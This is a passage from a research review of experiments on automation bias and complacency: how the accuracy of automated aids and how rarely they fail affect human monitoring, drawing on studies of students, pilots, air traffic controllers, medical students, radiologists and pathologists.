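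The eye movements also complicate the explanation based on hardened opinions. By the eighth block, people whose software had constant high accuracy were monitoring about as efficiently as the others, yet they still caught fewer failures. They may have looked at the gauges without taking in the readings, a lapse that Parasuraman and Manzey described, or they may have looked at the wrong moments. Ratings of trust reportedly did not rise to match the poorer monitoring. If so, it is hard to argue that these people missed failures because they had come to trust the software more.

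In another experiment that year, described in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the software's accuracy depended on context. These participants caught significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments in situations that had previously led to poor detection. Other differences between the groups could have contributed, but the result suggests that constant accuracy need not produce inattention if people know when to expect failures. The experiment does not show whether the same information would help people who had already used the software for months, because its participants had no earlier opinion of the software to revise.

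In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays at once, with accuracies of 70%, 85% and 95%. They caught roughly the same share of failures on each display and divided their attention about equally among them. This resembles the 1992 finding that the level of accuracy hardly mattered, but the reason may be different. People seem to have formed one opinion of the whole system and applied it to all three displays. Someone who had only the 95% display might have watched it less.

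Schuler and Yang followed 41 people who tracked a target while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats. People relied on the aid more over the four quarters of the experiment, and a significant number settled into an extreme strategy for using it. This fits the idea that people form an opinion of a machine and then stop revising it. But their scores also rose, and a settled opinion can be correct, so researchers need to measure errors before concluding that growing reliance is a problem.

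### How constancy turned into accuracy

The sentence from Lyell and Coiera's review that Kahn and colleagues quote, and date to 2016, when the review first appeared online, contrasts variable automation with automation that is "constantly highly accurate". Only experiments that compared constant with variable accuracy can support it. Three of those available to a review of research up to 2015 show what the comparison can establish:

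| Experiment | Levels in the constant groups | Does it separate constancy from high accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992–93 | 87.5% and 56.25% | Yes; constant accuracy did harm at both levels |
| Singh and colleagues, 1997 | 87.5% only | No; the variable software was also less accurate on average |
| Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004 | 87.5% and 56.25% | Only in part; constant high accuracy did worse than constant low |

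The sentence fairly describes one comparison. In all three experiments, people whose system had constant high accuracy caught fewer failures than people whose system had variable accuracy. But the sentence leaves out the constant-low groups, and readers will naturally take "highly" as part of the cause. That is misleading for the founding experiment, where constant low accuracy was about as harmful. The 1997 experiment leaves it unclear whether high accuracy was part of the cause. The 2004 results support "highly" but leave the role of "constantly" in doubt.

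Kahn and colleagues present the sentence as a consistent research finding and base their claim about higher accuracy on it. But the three experiments had about 60 participants in total, and the largest effect came from a comparison in which average accuracy was equal. Kahn and colleagues add that the paradox arises because automation bias is "primarily a human factors and training issue", though none of the three experiments tested training. Accuracy may still encourage over-reliance, and the 2004 replication gives this some support, but the conclusion needs evidence from experiments that compare different levels of accuracy, each held constant over time.

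The word "errors" also means different things in these studies. In the gauge experiments, the software's only errors were misses, meaning faults it failed to report. Kahn and colleagues are concerned with people who change their own answer to match the label they receive for an aircraft. An operator who accepts a wrong label has at least had her attention drawn to the aircraft, whereas a participant who missed a fault on a gauge may never have looked at the gauge. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, people overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which suggests that the type of failure can matter considerably.

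### From ten-minute blocks to months of service

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or other people without flying experience, and they faced no consequences for missing a fault. A trained officer has more reason to check for faults and knows better what to look for, but may also have more to do. Whether accuracy was constant or changing made a difference only when participants had to handle several tasks at once, so the effect could be larger in a busy command post than in the simulator, despite the officer's training.

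Even the "high" accuracy of 87.5% meant a failure every five minutes. Over the ten blocks before the shutdown, people with constant high accuracy had 20 failures to catch, those with variable accuracy had 45, and those with constant low accuracy had 70. When failures are months apart, as they may be in military service, an operator sees too few to tell whether accuracy is constant, so its constancy may no longer affect how she responds.

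How quickly accuracy changes also matters. In the experiment, good and bad blocks alternated every ten minutes, so every participant who received advice of variable accuracy had seen both kinds within 20 minutes. The accuracy of a real image classifier is more likely to change with the season, the terrain or the enemy's tactics. Suppose a classifier works well all summer and poorly in winter fog, and crews rotate every four months. Its accuracy varies over the year, but a crew that serves from May to August sees constant accuracy, and the next crew has no experience of its poor performance when the fog arrives.

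## Laboratory experiments on how accurate the advice is and how rarely it fails

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied the accuracy of automation and found that people caught a smaller share of its failures as it became more accurate. They found no level of accuracy low enough to eliminate complacency. Even when the automation failed often, people caught fewer faults than when they monitored by hand. This study is more relevant to the claim that better software makes people less careful than the well-known comparison of constant and variable accuracy is.

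Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots, about twice as many as in the three experiments behind the claim about constant accuracy. Participants trained for 30 or 60 minutes with automation of low, moderate or high accuracy, then looked for its failures in a flight simulation. High constant accuracy again increased complacency. It also lowered the mental workload participants reported, as one would expect if they had handed part of the job to the automation.

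Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, compared four levels of accuracy and also recorded where people looked. Their 65 engineering students did much the same three tasks as people in the founding experiment. An alarm lit up when a gauge went wrong, but the student still had to find the gauge and reset it. The four alarms differed in how many of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block they missed. A fifth group had no alarm. Each group had 13 students, who worked for three blocks:

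| Accuracy of the alarm | Faults the alarm missed (whole group) | Share of these that students caught | Faults per block that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 156 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 87.5% | 78 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 93.75% | 39 | 51% | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that students acted on every alarm. If they did, fewer faults went uncaught with the more accurate alarms, even though students caught a smaller share of the faults those alarms missed.

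The fall from 75% to 51% was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against an effect because each student with the most accurate alarm had only three failures to catch in half an hour. By the last block, the four groups with alarms no longer differed measurably in the total share of faults detected. Students with the worst alarm had made up for its failures by watching the gauges about as much as students with no alarm. Their tracking had started out better than everyone else's but fell to the same level.

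Students who used the more accurate alarms underestimated them. They thought the 87.5% alarm was 80% accurate and the 93.75% alarm was 87% accurate. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid, so telling either group the software's true error rate might have made them check less.

### Why accuracy sometimes makes no difference

In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, the 2019 experiment with three displays, accuracy made little difference to the share of failures that participants caught. Participants did worse when the experimenters raised the workload, so the test could detect a difference. But they may have judged the three displays as one system, whereas each of Onnasch's students knew only one alarm.

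*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. In its experiment, 36 students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. An on-screen adviser was right 82% of the time in one session and 50% of the time in another, and a third session had no adviser. Each session had 400 trials, and the students learned after each trial whether they had answered correctly. When the advice was wrong, they made more errors with the 82% adviser than with the 50% one.

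Zhang and colleagues then gave another 36 students the same task, with the advisers in random order from trial to trial. The advisers' accuracy no longer significantly affected how students handled wrong advice. Students still scored better overall with the 82% adviser, but a more accurate adviser will raise scores even if people treat it the same as a less accurate one.

The task had only two possible answers, so a student who answered wrongly when the advice was wrong gave the same answer as the adviser. The paper's error rate on these trials is therefore also the rate at which students followed wrong advice, though it includes cases in which a student would have made the same mistake alone. The rate in the first experiment is probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students for getting most of the difficult shapes wrong when the 82% adviser was wrong. They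 took these errors as a sign that the students were not trying, but severe automation bias would produce the same pattern.

Onnasch and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the findings. People may decide either to rely on a machine or not, rather than adjust their checking by degrees. If one operator stopped checking at 60% accuracy, another at 75% and a third at 90%, the group's average amount of checking would decline fairly smoothly as accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, although each person switched only once. An experiment that tested only accuracy levels above most people's switching points would find no effect. The eye movements of Onnasch's students fit this idea in part, since those with the 68.75% alarm behaved much like students without one, while those with other alarms relied on theirs.

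### One failure in a whole session

A more accurate machine usually also fails less often, so the effects of accuracy and of rare failures are hard to separate. The students in Onnasch's experiment all faced 16 faults per block, so the most accurate alarm also gave them the fewest failures to find. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing a 90% accurate classifier that handles ten aircraft an hour with a 99% accurate one that handles a hundred, since both would make one error an hour. If people caught the same share of errors from each, the rarity of failures would be a likelier explanation for over-reliance than accuracy.

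In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people on a system that failed only once per session, either early or late. They too reported that people monitored a highly reliable system less efficiently. By the time of a late failure, people have seen the system work correctly for longer and have also been monitoring it for longer, so any difference between early and late failures could come from misplaced confidence or from fatigue.

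Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used levels of accuracy closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and had to catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic accuracy "severely impaired" their monitoring. Their monitoring also worsened as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays took more thought to read.

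As accuracy rose, participants reported more trust and monitored less well. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same two experiments. Bailey found that people who reported more trust and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. Trust may not have caused the poorer monitoring, because accuracy could raise trust and reduce checking separately. In Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 replication, reported trust did not rise to match the poorer monitoring.

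The US Naval Research Laboratory group that ran the 2019 experiment later tested almost perfect automation. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to supervise three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, and 67% caught the false alarm. An overall score for the session would barely reflect these failures, because the automation was wrong only twice.

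In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to alerts about simulated recordings of an unborn baby's heartbeat. One group used a system with low accuracy, another used one with high accuracy, and a third used one that gave a single wrong alert. Everyone in the third group followed the wrong alert, though they reported no more trust in the system than the other groups did.

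### Is the first failure special?

These results are consistent with a first-failure effect, in which people do worse at a machine's first failure than at later ones, but they do not establish it. An experiment with a single failure has no later one to compare it with. Foroughi and colleagues included two failures, but of different kinds, and false alarms may be easier to catch whatever their order. The effect is still plausible, because trust fell among their participants who caught a failure and rose among those who did not, so someone who has caught one might watch more closely for the next.

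Other evidence counts against the effect as a general rule. In the founding experiment, participants whose automation had constant accuracy faced 20 or 70 failures and kept missing two-thirds of them. Bailey and Scerbo's participants became worse at monitoring with experience. In experiments by Victor Riley, summarised in MITRE's review, students could use an aid that was 50% or 90% accurate to sort letters from numbers. The proportion who used it did not fall after it failed. When Riley tested pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

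Whether people notice the failures may explain the disagreement. An operator who never learns of the first failure responds to the second as if it were the first, which is why people learned nothing from most failures in the founding experiment. A fair test would give the same people the same kind of failure several times and tell only half of them about each one they had missed.

Noticing a decline is harder still, because errors also come in runs by chance. Suppose a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 80% without warning and its operator notices half of its errors. Over the next 20 aircraft she will notice two on average. She would have noticed two or more about one time in eleven even if accuracy had stayed at 95%.

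*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* measures this difficulty by reanalysing a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose accuracy fell by different amounts. The analysis estimates how far accuracy must fall before half of them report a failure within a given period. This shows how much an aid can deteriorate before people realise it, but doesn't measure how often they follow its advice. A participant could correct many wrong labels without concluding that the aid had changed, or follow a dozen before reaching that conclusion.

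### The 70% threshold

Less accurate aids keep people more alert, but a poor aid can still leave them worse off than having no aid. In 2007 the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that this happens below an accuracy of about 70%, and later papers often cite that number as a threshold.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain how Wickens and Dixon got the 70% figure. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect diagnostic aid and people without one. They included only experiments in which users could see the raw information and knew that the aid made errors. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. A few scored 2 or −2 because performance at one level of accuracy was significantly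 better or worse than at another level that already differed from no aid. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line through the scores, which crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

This scoring counts a tiny improvement in a large experiment as a success and a substantial one in a small experiment as nothing. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the interval now ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to be of much use to a designer.

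All nine negative effects in the reanalysis came from two studies by the same research group. Both used similar flight simulations in which the aided task was not the main one. Without those two studies, there is no crossing point to estimate. When people had only the aided task, every comparison favoured the aid. An aid with 67% accuracy improved performance in an artificial visual search by about three standard deviations, and one with 71% accuracy improved experienced drivers' performance by about one. Onnasch's students who had the alarm that was right on 68.75% of faults also detected more faults than those with no alarm, although the alarm saved them no attention.

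The 70% figure is therefore better evidence about busy people than about aids in general. Even useless advice takes time to read. In Zhang's experiment, students answered more slowly with an adviser that was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, than with no adviser. Someone with nothing else to do has time for this, but a pilot who looks away from her route to investigate a bad alarm may not.

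Busy people also have the most reason to accept a poor aid, because it frees attention for their other work. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation. Riley's results fit it too, since about 35% of the students used the aid under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. Accepting a poor aid may be reasonable if the other work matters more, even when performance on the aided task gets worse.

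Accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging courses was good enough to display more prominently. It passed their 65% mark when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, but not when they left those pairs out. Similarly, a military search program that scans 10,000 patches of ground, one of which contains a missile launcher, could reach 99.99% accuracy by never flagging anything.

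### Very accurate aids that people overrule

People also lose much of the benefit of an accurate aid by rejecting its advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) analysed data from 101 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right 76% of the time alone and 85% of the time with an aid that was itself right on 82 of 84 pairs (97.6%).

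Most of the remaining errors must have come from overruling the aid when it was right. Even if everyone had accepted both of its wrong answers, that would account for only 2.4 of the 15 percentage points. In a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate aid, most participants improved, and those who trusted the aid more relative to themselves improved more. On average, participants still did worse than the aid alone, though a few scored 100%.

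Carragher and colleagues measured overall accuracy rather than how often participants followed the aid's advice, and accuracy mattered more for this aid. Training participants to be more suspicious of it would probably have made them worse at the task. More suspicion could still be worthwhile if the aid's few mistakes did far more harm than its users' own, as when a border officer admits an impostor.

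### False alarms and misses

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between what people do when an alarm sounds and what they do when it is silent. If a system gives many false alarms, people should respond to its alarms more slowly or ignore them. If it misses many real events, they should stop treating silence as a sign of safety and watch the raw information themselves. In the simplest version of the theory, each type of failure weakens only one of these responses.

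Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a fault. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were 60% accurate, one giving false alarms and the other missing faults. The experimenters told these two groups which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right.

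| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in 80 trials | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
| Wrong outputs that students followed | 35% | 5% |
| Correct alarms that students accepted | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences that students accepted | 92% | 82% |
| Team error rate (calculated from the rows above) | 18% | 11% |

Students who had the alarm that missed faults almost never missed one themselves. There was a fault on 32 of the 72 trials in which the alarm was silent, so they had good reason to check. This vigilance also led them to report nonexistent faults on 18% of the trials in which the alarm was correctly silent.

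False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms scored 2.04 on a standard measure of how well people tell faults from normal readings, while those with no alarm scored 3.03. Students whose alarm was prone to misses scored 2.61, which did not differ significantly from no alarm. False alarms also made students distrust the alarm when it was silent, although this alarm never missed a fault. Even on trials when no alarm sounded, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm. Meyer's two responses are therefore not fully separate.

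In an earlier experiment, false alarms slowed people down. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for ten equipment failures. While inspecting a target, pilots without an alarm caught 92% of the failures. Those with a 60% accurate alarm caught 42% if it was prone to false alarms and 58% if it was prone to misses. When they were not busy, pilots in all groups caught every failure.

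When busy, pilots used to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with four seconds for pilots used to misses. During quieter periods, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 19% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without an alarm. This extra watching did not help them catch more failures when they were busy. The detection rates combine failures that the alarm announced with those it missed, so they do not measure how often pilots followed the alarm system when it was wrong.

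Foroughi and colleagues found the reverse of Dixon's pattern. People let more misses through than false alarms, as they had in the 2019 experiment. The frequency of failures probably explains much of the difference. Dixon's students met 32 misses in 40 minutes and let 5% of them through, while Foroughi's participants met one miss in 40 minutes and 66% of participants let it through. A false alarm draws attention even when it is rare, but people catch a miss only if they are already checking, and they stop checking when the system has never missed anything before.

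This makes it risky to assume that false alarms do more harm than misses in a mature military system. That rule may hold for a new sensor that raises alarms all day. When software rarely makes either error, an analyst is more likely to overlook an enemy launcher that it left unmarked than to accept a lorry that it wrongly marked.

### Failures too rare for a laboratory

None of these experiments tested an error rate anywhere near as low as one in several thousand. If a classifier is wrong once in 5,000 aircraft and a participant judges one aircraft every ten seconds, she would see about one error every 14 hours. Suppose each participant sees one error, and 50% of one group and 70% of another follow the wrong advice. An experimenter would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which amounts to about 2,600 hours of testing for a single comparison.

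Experimenters can avoid waiting for a rare error by planting one in the first hour, as Foroughi and colleagues did. But their participants had then seen the machine work well for only minutes rather than a year. Participants also come to a laboratory expecting something to happen, and in many of these experiments the researchers told them the machine would make mistakes.

While conditions stay normal, uncertainty about how often operators follow wrong advice has a limited effect on the number of errors. A classifier that is wrong once in 5,000 cases makes two errors in 10,000. If operators follow two-thirds of its errors, 1.3 get through on average, and if they follow all of them, two do. But if jamming cuts the classifier's accuracy to 70% and operators carry on as before, between 2,000 and 3,000 errors get through per 10,000 cases.

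## Experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were new to their task. Practice should make checking more worthwhile, because an expert's checks succeed more often. In the earlier example with the 99.8% limit, an operator who catches nine in ten errors instead of half should keep checking until the machine's accuracy passes about 99.9%. It is less certain that experts do check more, since they may also be busier.

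### Pilots

Knowing how to fly seems to give pilots little protection against complacency. After the original experiment on constant and variable accuracy, members of the same research group tested pilots on a flight simulation. The pilots became complacent much as non-pilots had, according to a review by Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*. In another experiment in the review, people who first did all three tasks by hand for an hour were no less complacent afterwards than people who did so for half an hour.

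Scott Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general-aviation pilots, all qualified to fly on instruments, in a simulator with a system that warns of engine trouble. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports that the pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with this system than when they watched the engine instruments themselves. Watching engine instruments is a routine part of flying, so unfamiliar laboratory tasks can't fully explain why pilots become complacent.

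Experience with the equipment may matter more than flying experience. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who developed the rating scale for complacency potential, thought that this potential leads to actual neglect only under certain conditions, including unfamiliar equipment, high workload from bad weather or heavy traffic, fatigue, and poor communication within the crew or with the ground. A pilot with 5,000 flying hours is still a beginner with new software, and armed forces put many experienced people in that position when they introduce new decision-support systems.

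### Air traffic controllers

An early air traffic control experiment found almost no harm from an imperfect aid. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 university students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students had 90 seconds to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half of them had an aid that flagged such pairs, and the experimenters warned this group that the aid would miss a few. It missed two of 24, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end.

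| Pair that the aid missed | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| First: noticed by | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| First: average time to notice | 28 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Second: noticed by | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Second: average time to notice | 26 seconds | 24 seconds |

Students with the aid took twice as long to notice its first failure, but by the second failure the two groups no longer differed significantly. This looks like a first-failure effect, although everyone with the aid did notice the first failure and was only slower to do so. The groups converged mainly because the students without an aid became slower, as people tend to do on a long watch, although noticing the first failure should have made those with the aid more watchful.

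The null result for missed pairs is weak evidence of no effect. With 20 students in each group, the figures for the second pair are compatible with the aid lowering detection by as much as 30 percentage points. The generous time limit also hid some of the effect. If the students had been given only ten seconds, as some participants were in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task, many of their slow detections would have counted as misses.

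The students also had to spot a simpler event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Those with the aid noticed the Xs as quickly as those without it, so they were evidently still scanning the screen. But noticing that two aircraft share an altitude requires comparing two numbers, while the Xs are visible at a glance. For a while, the students with the aid may have kept looking at the altitudes without comparing them.

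Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for choosing their routes. A reliable conflict detector improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the detector failed, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict manually than with its help. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display.

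Workload probably explains more of the difference in results than expertise does, because the students only had to monitor the screen, while the controllers also had to manage traffic. The eye movements support the theory that people shift attention away from an automated task, but they are not conclusive, since less careful controllers might both look less and miss more for some other reason. They also contrast with Bagheri and Jamieson's results, in which people with highly accurate software eventually monitored about as efficiently as others but still caught fewer failures.

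A conflict detector can also draw attention away from a controller's own search, even when it works as designed. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tracked controllers' eye movements in the field to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come too close to each other in 2011 and 2012 although the detector had worked as designed. Their results suggest that time spent examining conflicts the tool has found may come at the expense of looking for others. If a tool flags two pairs of aircraft a minute and each takes 20 seconds to examine, the controller has only 20 seconds left to search for others. She may then miss a conflict without having trusted the tool too much. An analyst whose software flags every suspicious vehicle could have the same problem, and telling her to be more sceptical of the flags would make it worse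 if she then spent longer on each one.

### Medical students and wrong alerts

Medical experiments show more clearly how often people follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients, in cases that resembled work they would soon do in hospitals. Each patient's list of medicines included one that would have been harmful.

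For three patients, the software gave a correct alert about the harmful medicine. For three others, it gave no alert about the harmful medicine and a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students had no alerts. The students could always open a standard drug reference, and the experimenters told them to trust it over the software if the two differed.

| Error | No alerts | Software right | Software wrong |
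|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the harmful medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Compared with no alerts, wrong support raised omission errors by 25 to 33 percentage points and commission errors by 52 to 66 points, depending on the type of case. When the software was wrong, students made more omission errors than commission errors, mainly because they missed half of the harmful medicines even without software. The fairest comparison counts only the decisions they would have got right on their own. Missing alerts led them to miss 56% of the harmful medicines they would otherwise have caught, and false alerts led them to reject 61% of the safe medicines they would otherwise have prescribed, so the two types of failure did about equal harm by this measure.

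The experimenters told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them. In fact, the software was wrong for three of the six patients for whom students could use it. A student who believed the description would have overestimated the software's accuracy, and could have discovered this only by looking up the medicines. A soldier with new software may likewise rely on what the manufacturer or her commander has told her about its accuracy. An inflated claim might make her as uncritical as a long run of correct advice would. The experiment could not test this, because every student heard the same description.

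Students could make up to two errors per patient. On average, they made 0.57 without software, 0.14 when the software was right and 1.42 when it was wrong. If students had behaved the same way however accurate the software was, software that was right for two-thirds of patients would have left the number of errors unchanged, and software that was right for 95% would have reduced it by almost two-thirds. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although a pharmacist judged one of the nine harmful prescriptions potentially lethal and five others serious.

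The students also overrode some correct alerts and prescribed the harmful medicine, often because it was meant to treat the patient's condition or because the patient already took it regularly. The same group can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

### Ten correct suggestions in a row

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated how suspicious breast X-rays looked, with a suggested rating beside each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

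| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right and by 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would have seen little benefit from experience. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases when the suggestion was wrong.

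These figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, not ratings made with and without advice, so they do not measure how much harm the suggestions did. Radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 images on their own. Some wrong ratings may also have differed from the suggestion, so the error rates of 80% and 55% are upper limits on how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions. If accuracy with right suggestions stayed the same throughout the experiment, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the last 40 images correctly and the most experienced about 71%. The suggestions were right for 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would then have done better by accepting every suggestion, and the most experienced about as well.

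The run of ten correct suggestions made the advice look better than it was. A system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten cases in a row right. A radiologist who initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely should have estimated the system's accuracy at about 92% after those ten suggestions. The theories of premature cognitive commitment and of declining attention also predict over-reliance after such a start.

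Dratsch's experiment cannot show how much the initial run of correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw it. They might have followed just as many wrong suggestions if the errors had begun with the first image. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same 50 images with the same 12 wrong suggestions, spreading the errors over the whole session for one group and limiting them to the last 40 images for the other. The advice would be equally accurate overall for both groups, so a difference between them would come from the order of the errors.

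### Pathologists, physicians and language models

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that experience also reduced reliance among pathologists. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led to "negative consultations", in which an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier research had found in other medical fields.

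This 7% is not comparable with the much higher rates among Lyell's students. A negative consultation requires the person to be right at first, whereas a following rate on wrong advice also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. The rate of negative consultations can also depend on how often the machine is wrong. As a share of all cases, 7% could mean that the machine was wrong in 10% of cases and people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 70% of those, or that it was wrong in half of cases and people switched in 14% of those. A low rate of negative consultations is therefore poor evidence that experts check advice well.

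Pathologists could also move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, in which the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. Weighting the two almost equally can be sensible, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both.

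A more accurate adviser should get more weight, which makes its occasional large errors more damaging. Suppose a pathologist's estimates are typically off by ten percentage points and an AI system's by five, and their errors are independent. Her best general policy is to average the two estimates, giving the AI's a weight of 0.8. If the AI is off by 40 points on an unusual image and her own estimate is correct, this policy puts her final estimate off by 32 points, compared with 20 if she had weighted the two equally.

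Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Pathologists with more professional experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. Confidence in a decision made with an AI may therefore be a poor sign that the operator has checked it.

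In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. But physicians can also make too little use of a language model. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A ready-made suggestion next to an image may be easier to accept than an answer that a physician has to ask for and interpret, which could explain why physicians over-rely in some settings and not in others.

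Doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice does not cancel the benefits of good advice. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Dratsch's experiment made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which helps researchers study how doctors follow advice but is a poor guide to total errors in a clinic. Sánchez considers the evidence too weak to establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

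The same review raises doubts about whether expertise will last. In one study, doctors detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop. If routine use does weaken unaided skill, future radiologists who learn the job with AI may be less able to resist wrong advice than today's experienced radiologists.

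### How hard the advice is to check

Students in the prescribing experiment worked on one patient at a time and still made many errors when the software was wrong. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that a single task can be enough for automation bias when advice is hard to verify. Two of the experiments above illustrate this, because participants in both had one main job and an aid that sometimes failed to warn them:

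| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Harmful medicines |
|---|---|---|
| What a check involves | Comparing two numbers on the screen | Comparing a patient's history with a drug reference |
| Problems missed without an aid | 10% | 49% |
| Problems missed when the aid gave no warning | 12.5% | 78% |

In the radar task, people were good at finding problems both alone and with an aid. In the prescribing task, they were much less successful alone, and their success rate fell by more than half when the software gave no alert. The prescribing software also failed more often, for half of the patients, whereas the radar aid missed 8% of the pairs it should have flagged. If accuracy alone determined how much people relied on an aid, the students using the prescribing software should have been more watchful than the people using the radar aid. The difficulty of checking may have outweighed the effect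 of accuracy, or the students may not have known how often the software was wrong.

Lyell and colleagues tested directly whether difficulty affects automation bias and found no effect. Their simpler cases contained six pieces of information and three medicines, and their complex cases contained 17 and eight. Students made about as many automation-bias errors in both. However, without alerts they missed 46% of the harmful medicines in the simple cases and 48% in the complex ones, so the extra information had not made the problems noticeably harder to find. Interrupting students to make them calculate a dose had no clear effect either, perhaps because the half-finished prescription on the screen reminded them where they had stopped. Bailey and Scerbo found worse monitoring when displays took more thought to read, so difficulty remains a plausible explanation but needs a better test.

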